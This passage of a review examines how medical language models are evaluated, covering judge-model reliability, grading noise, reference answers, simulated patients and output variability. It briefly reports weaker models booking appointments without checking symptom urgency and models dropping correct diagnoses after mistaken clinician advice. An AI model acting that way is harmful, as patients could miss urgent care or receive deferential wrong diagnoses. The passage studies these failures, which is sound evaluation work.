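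A complete list of possible diagnoses still matters. If pre-eclampsia is missing from the list for a pregnant woman with a headache, nobody may check her urine. The omission is harmless only if she doesn't have the disease, and nobody knows that at the start of a case.

Rao and colleagues also introduced a summary score, PrIME-LLM, which they built to penalise uneven performance. HealthDay describes it as the normalised area of a polygon over five areas of clinical reasoning. Each area gets a spoke on a chart, the model's accuracy sets a point on each spoke, and lines join the points. For accuracies *a* to *e*, the area as a share of the maximum is:

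(*ab* + *bc* + *cd* + *de* + *ea*) / 5

A model that scores 90% in four areas and 20% in the fifth averages 76%, but its polygon on a radar chart covers only 56% of the maximum. A drawback of scoring by polygon size is that the order of the spokes can change the result. With two areas at 20% and three at 90%, the score is 40% if the weak areas are next to each other and 31% if they aren't.

### Why physicians win some comparisons and lose others

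Stronger models don't explain the better results. AMIE used a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, and o1 dates from 2024, while the models that did much worse than clinicians in the triage conversations included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which are much newer. AMIE's guidelines, persistent record and time to compare drafts may have helped it in the *Nature* study, but o1 did well without these.

The task probably matters more. Naming a disease from a few clues relies heavily on medical knowledge, which models have a great deal of. Assigning a triage level also requires knowing how urgently emergency staff would treat the patient and how many tests and treatments they would use. A model could correctly suspect a heart attack and still wrongly put the patient at level 3.

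The form of the evidence may also matter. Brodeur and colleagues used hospital cases in which clinicians had already asked the questions and decided which answers to record. Srirag and colleagues' models also did better with written records than with simulated conversations. Readers of a conversation have to pick out what matters from greetings, repetition and vague answers, and the clinicians managed this while the models mostly didn't.

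Differences in scoring explain much of the contrast with the forum study. That study, like script concordance tests, used the experts' own answers as the standard, and the models got no credit for useful additions. The specialists in the AMIE study rewarded completeness and precision in both the model's and the physicians' plans. If they had rated the forum replies this way, the professionals would probably have lost marks for leaving out doses and follow-up, even where their advice was sound.

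Finally, the physicians worked under very different conditions. Those in the triage study read a conversation and assigned a level, which is close to what they do at work. The physicians compared with AMIE had to question a patient by typing, without seeing or hearing them, and then write a detailed plan. Doctors who see patients remotely normally use video or the telephone. Palepu and colleagues had good reasons to choose text, because people use chatbots that way and it made it easier to hide which side was the model. But the choice also meant that the physicians, unlike the model, were not working in their usual medium.

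AMIE has since been tested with real patients in a small feasibility study, described in the supplement to the *Nature* paper. It took patients' histories before urgent care appointments at an academic medical centre. Safety supervisors watched every chat and never had to stop one. Blinded raters found no significant difference between AMIE's plans and the physicians' in appropriateness or safety. Each patient had only one visit, so the study doesn't test revision, but AMIE did not show the large lead it had earlier over physicians who typed to actors playing patients.

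## How far can these scores be trusted?

Most of these scores depend on an LLM judge, and some research teams have checked their judges much more carefully than others. The reference answers, the patients and the models' randomness also add uncertainty.

### How good are the judges?

A judge model's accuracy depends heavily on its instructions. For MedMT-Bench, Yang and colleagues compared six judge models with human graders. Without guidance specific to each case, the judges agreed with the humans 38% to 41% of the time. The team then added yes-or-no questions about each case, called test points, such as whether the model being tested had worked out that "gentle collagen booster" meant a skin product mentioned earlier. Agreement rose to between 85% and 92%.

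Agreement of 40% is very poor for a pass-or-fail grade. The human graders passed about 47% of the seven leading models' replies, so a judge that passed them all would have agreed with the humans more often. Even at 92%, a judge gets about 32 of 400 cases wrong. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came close to the human totals and didn't obviously favour its own replies. But it ranked Claude 4 Opus above Claude 4 Sonnet, the reverse of the human order, and gave GPT-5 71% on the interference task, compared with the humans' 61%.

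The judge in ROUNDS was too generous but seldom too strict. Two resident physicians confirmed only 69% of the matches it had accepted, and they found just one valid match in 68 ratings of answers it had rejected. Fang and colleagues report that most of the unconfirmed matches were related diagnoses, such as a more specific form of the right disease. Overall, the physicians chose the same option as the judge on 80.7% of ratings, close to the 84.6% of items on which they agreed with each other.

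Munnangi and Savage did not validate their forum scores against structured physician ratings, leaving that to future work. This matters most for their consistency score, because the usual gap within a GPT-5 conversation was half a mark. The result therefore depends on whether GPT-4o, the judge, can reliably tell a fully correct reply from one that lacks a key recommendation.

*PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) used a panel of models to score health assistants from 1 to 5 on six qualities, such as triage and safety. The panel's "adjacent agreement" with clinicians, meaning scores no more than one point apart, was 79% to 93%. That was at least as high as the clinicians' agreement with each other, but adjacent agreement is a loose standard. By this measure, a judge that gave every conversation a 4 would agree with any clinician who gave a 3, 4 or 5. Such a panel can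 separate good assistants from bad ones, but a one-point change between two turns would mean little.

A judge can also give the same grade every time and still be wrong. *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts* (Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues, 2026) had four models grade 122 patient summaries written by medical students, five times each. Claude Sonnet 4 gave almost identical scores every time but matched the experts on only 71% of ratings, even with the best prompt.

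### How grading errors create false changes

Grading errors distort measures of change more than they distort averages. Suppose a model gives the same correct diagnosis at two checkpoints in each of 100 cases. The judge grades each answer correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent:

| | Second answer marked right | Second answer marked wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer marked right | 81 | 9 | 90 |
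| First answer marked wrong | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The measured accuracy is 90% at both checkpoints, which is 10 points too low but correctly shows no trend. However, 18 of the 100 answers appear to change, so a tester would report a loss rate of 10% (9 out of 90) and a correction rate of 90% (9 out of 10) for a model that never changed an answer.

ROUNDS shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. When the team regraded 6,102 unchanged conversations, about 3% of the labels changed, but accuracy moved by at most 0.8 points in any group. After the neighbours' advice, GPT-5-mini replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one in 15 cases (1.4%). Grading noise could explain most of these, but not the 116 cases in which the model did so after the clinicians' advice.

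Judging errors distort measured changes less when they repeat. If a judge wrongly accepts the same related diagnosis at both checkpoints, the average score is too high but no false change appears. Errors are most misleading when they depend on what the tester changed. Before any advice in ROUNDS, a model wrote a diagnosis in its own words, which the judge might generously match to the right option. After the advice, many models named the suggested disease, which left less room for generous matching. Part of the measured drop could therefore come from undeserved credit in the scores before the advice.

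Xia (2026), in *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis*, found a case of this kind of error. The study used 400 real hospital cases in six styles, including anxious, very polite and less educated, with the same medical facts in each. A common metric counts how many key terms from the case appear in the reply. By that metric, the less educated style made models lose 6.85 percentage points of the facts. Nearly all of the loss came from the main symptom, because the models had repeated the patient's "a heavy pressure in the chest" where the metric expected "retrosternal crushing pain". A tester who used this metric to measure memory would have wrongly concluded that the models had forgotten facts that were still in their replies.

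### What counts as the right update?

Even a perfect judge can only compare an answer with the reference it is given. In the headache case, three common references would reward different behaviour:

| Reference answer | What counts as right | What it can get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A physician's forum reply | Covering the points that this physician chose to make | Marks down good advice that differs, and ignores anything the physician forgot |
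| A level recorded at triage | Level 2 at every checkpoint | Marks down "not urgent" at turn 1, when she had reported only a mild headache |
| An examination key | "Pre-eclampsia" | Ignores whether the model withdrew the ibuprofen advice |

The triage label makes updates particularly hard to measure because it doesn't change as the case unfolds. A model that sensibly starts at level 4 and moves to level 2 when the flashing lights appear will score worse than one that guesses level 2 from the start. A fairer reference would come from clinicians who saw only what the model had seen at each checkpoint, as in Mehandru and colleagues' emergency cases.

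The choice of reference can also change how good a model looks. In KlinikeBench, clinicians wrote 333 cases and listed the questions and tests that each one required. Fang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 reached the right diagnosis in 90.7% of cases but met every requirement in only 29.4%. Meeting every requirement doesn't guarantee a good conversation. Qwen3-4B, a small trained model, passed one case despite writing garbled sentences to the patient.

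### How realistic are the patients?

Tests that split exam questions into parts, such as MINT and ROUNDS, eventually give the model every fact. The question writers chose those facts to lead to one best answer, and they seldom include a patient who misremembers a date, corrects herself or gets better. These tests are therefore better at measuring whether a model can combine facts than whether it can withdraw an earlier conclusion.

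Simulated patients let the model ask questions, but they introduce another source of error. *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026) describes a patient simulator as part of the measurement instrument, because its answers determine what evidence the model can get. When the KlinikeBench team replaced the simulator on a subset of 50 cases, the overall ranking of eight models stayed similar but the leader changed. GPT-6 Astra came first when GPT-5.4-mini played the patient, and Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 tied for first when Claude Haiku 4.5 did. Each swap required new conversations, so chance may account for some of the change.

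Researchers usually check simulators by asking clinicians how realistic they seem. In PatientAgentBench, clinicians gave the conversations an average of 4.78 out of 5, though they noticed that patients sometimes used phrases such as "crisis level symptoms". Such phrases make an emergency easier to spot. Just over half of the simulated patients were also designed to be cooperative, and only 6% had the "confused" personality, which includes forgetting details.

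In KlinikeBench, 30 clinicians rated the simulated conversations as more human-like than the reference conversations (3.76 against 3.45 out of 5). This doesn't show that the simulator behaves like a real patient, because the reference conversations weren't recordings of patients. They came from MTS-Dialog, a collection that annotators wrote from clinical notes. Clinicians may also prefer a patient who answers clearly, though real patients can be less clear.

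Privacy makes it difficult to compare simulated patients with real ones, so *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compares them with human actors. Actors have limits too. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026) points out that online participants playing a role have less at stake than real patients and may react less emotionally.

The strongest evidence that this matters comes from a randomised study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. The models assessed medical scenarios well on their own, but people using them judged urgency no better than a control group and were worse at identifying the relevant conditions. Users left out information and often failed to take up the model's correct suggestions. Two common ways of testing medical models didn't reveal these problems.

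This affects both what the patient tells the model and what she takes in from its reply. If the woman with the headache never mentions her pregnancy, the model has nothing to update on. If it changes its advice in the middle of a long reply and she misses the change, a judge may give it full marks even though she takes the ibuprofen. Real transcripts avoid some of these problems, but as in the forum threads, the patient was replying to someone other than the model.

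### Would the model have changed its answer anyway?

Language models can give different answers to the same input. Testers often reduce this variation by setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. Some variation remains, and *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) cites work that traces part of it to rounding. Computers round numbers as they add them, so grouping requests differently on a server can slightly change the totals and occasionally change which word the model picks.

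Xia ran every case three times at temperature zero. These are the shares of cases in which all three runs gave the same leading diagnosis:

| Model | Same diagnosis in all three runs |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 92.0% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 79.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 58.0% |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 17.8% |

Some of the differences may only be in wording. Still, a change between two checkpoints means much less for a small model than for a leading one, and several experiments on updating relied on small models.

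*From Mutation to Medication* (2026) shows how large this variation can be in cancer care. It tests whether models endorse drugs that a tumour's mutations make ineffective. At temperature 1, all three runs agreed on 75.6% to 88.8% of cases, depending on the model. If each verdict is yes or no, two of the three possible pairs of runs differ whenever the three don't all agree, so two runs would disagree on about 7% to 16% of cases even though nothing about the patient had changed. The overall endorsement rate moved by at most 4.8 points because many of the changes cancelled out.

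To separate chance from a response to evidence, a tester can save the conversation just before a checkpoint and continue it in three ways:

1. Ask for the diagnosis again several times, with nothing added.
2. Add a message of similar length that shouldn't matter, such as a repeat of the earlier blood pressure reading, and then ask.
3. Add the new finding and then ask.

Suppose a model's diagnosis differs from its original one in 8% of plain repeats, 12% of runs with a neutral message and 30% of runs with a new finding. Then roughly 18 of the 30 percentage points are due to the finding, 4 to receiving any message at all, and 8 to chance. Without the first two conditions, the tester would attribute all 30 points to the finding.

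In MedEVM, Feng and colleagues added repeated findings and irrelevant sentences, which are neutral messages of this kind. The effect of these additions would be much easier to interpret alongside a rate for plain repeats.

Small test sets make the problem worse. KlinikeBench tested Claude Sonnet 5 on 50 cases, allowing it progressively more steps, and the model's pass rate went from 20% to 26%, then 22%, then 26%. Each change amounts to only two or three cases and could easily be chance.

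### A rubric for updating

Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, try to score updating directly. Their rubric, first released in September 2026 and revised in October, covers seven areas, including accuracy, diagnosis, uncertainty and safety. One part gives a score from 1 to 5 for "evidence-sensitive belief updating", and graders use it only when a case lets them see a change. The right-hand column applies it to the flashing lights at turn 4:

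| Score | What the rubric describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No revision after important evidence, or revision in the wrong direction | "It's still a tension headache" |
| 2 | A large overreaction or underreaction | "This is definitely pre-eclampsia" |
| 3 | The right direction, but without properly weighing the earlier odds or the strength of the evidence | Puts pre-eclampsia first and forgets that migraine is common |
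| 4 | About the right revision, with minor imprecision | Considers both, but is slightly too sure of one |
| 5 | A proportionate revision that weighs both and doesn't count related findings twice | Considers both, and explains why one normal reading doesn't rule out pre-eclampsia |

Graders have to judge each answer by the information the model had when it answered, which avoids the hindsight built into a fixed triage label. The rubric also keeps a high average from hiding dangerous mistakes. A response that scored 5 in six areas and 1 for safety would average 4.4, which looks excellent even if its advice to a woman seeing flashing lights was to wait until morning. Jiang and colleagues therefore have the case writers list the critical errors before anyone reads the responses. Any such error gets a separate flag, however high the other scores are.

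This is a sensible design, but nobody has yet tested whether graders agree when they use it, whether it measures what it is meant to, or whether it is useful in practice. The team recommends a pilot on 10 to 20 cases. Graders may find it hard to agree, since even trained examiners reached only fair-to-good agreement with an older teaching tool that the rubric draws on. To choose between a 3 and a 4, graders must also decide how far a judgment should have moved, and the two emergency physicians in Mehandru and colleagues' study gave the same rating only about half the time.

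### How old are the tested models?

In December 2026, the strongest public models include Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and the Gemini 4 family. Most of the experiments on updating used much older ones:

| Study | Main or newest model | Approximate age in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AMIE's three-visit consultations | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2½ years |
| Zeng and Zhang's intensive-care records | Qwen3-8B | 20 months |
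| The forum threads and MedMT-Bench | GPT-5 | 16 months |
| MINT | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 months |
| Srirag and colleagues' triage conversations | GPT-5.5 | 5 to 9 months |
| Manoranjan and colleagues' insistent patients | GPT-5.6 Luna | 5 months |
| KlinikeBench | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 months |
| Xia's hospital cases | Claude Fable 5.2 | Less than 1 month |

Newer models probably make fewer mistakes overall. In KlinikeBench, diagnostic accuracy rose from 66.4% for GPT-4o to 80.2% for GPT-5.4 and 87.4% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra also covered more of the required questions than GPT-5.4 (88.0% against 73.5%), but it completed all the required tests and other actions in fewer cases (39.3% against 53.2%). As a result, it met every requirement in only slightly more cases than GPT-5.4 (24.3% against 23.4%).

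PatientAgentBench also found that pass rates for triage ranged from 32% to 88% across ten models and 1,200 simulated patients. Weaker models often did what the patient asked, such as booking an appointment, without checking whether the symptoms were urgent. The leading models failed on safety in only 1% to 3% of cases.

Models may be slower to improve at resisting mistaken opinions. In a small extra test in ROUNDS, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in 84% of 50 cases before any advice and 68% after the clinicians' wrong suggestion. Its accuracy fell about as much as GPT-5-mini's, though from a higher starting point. Sonnet never abstained.

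The two studies with the newest models don't measure whether models revise their reasoning. Xia gave each model the whole case in one message, and KlinikeBench scores only the final diagnosis and the steps taken to reach it. However, the KlinikeBench team has released 13,962 of its recorded encounters, so other researchers could search them for early advice that a model should later have withdrawn.
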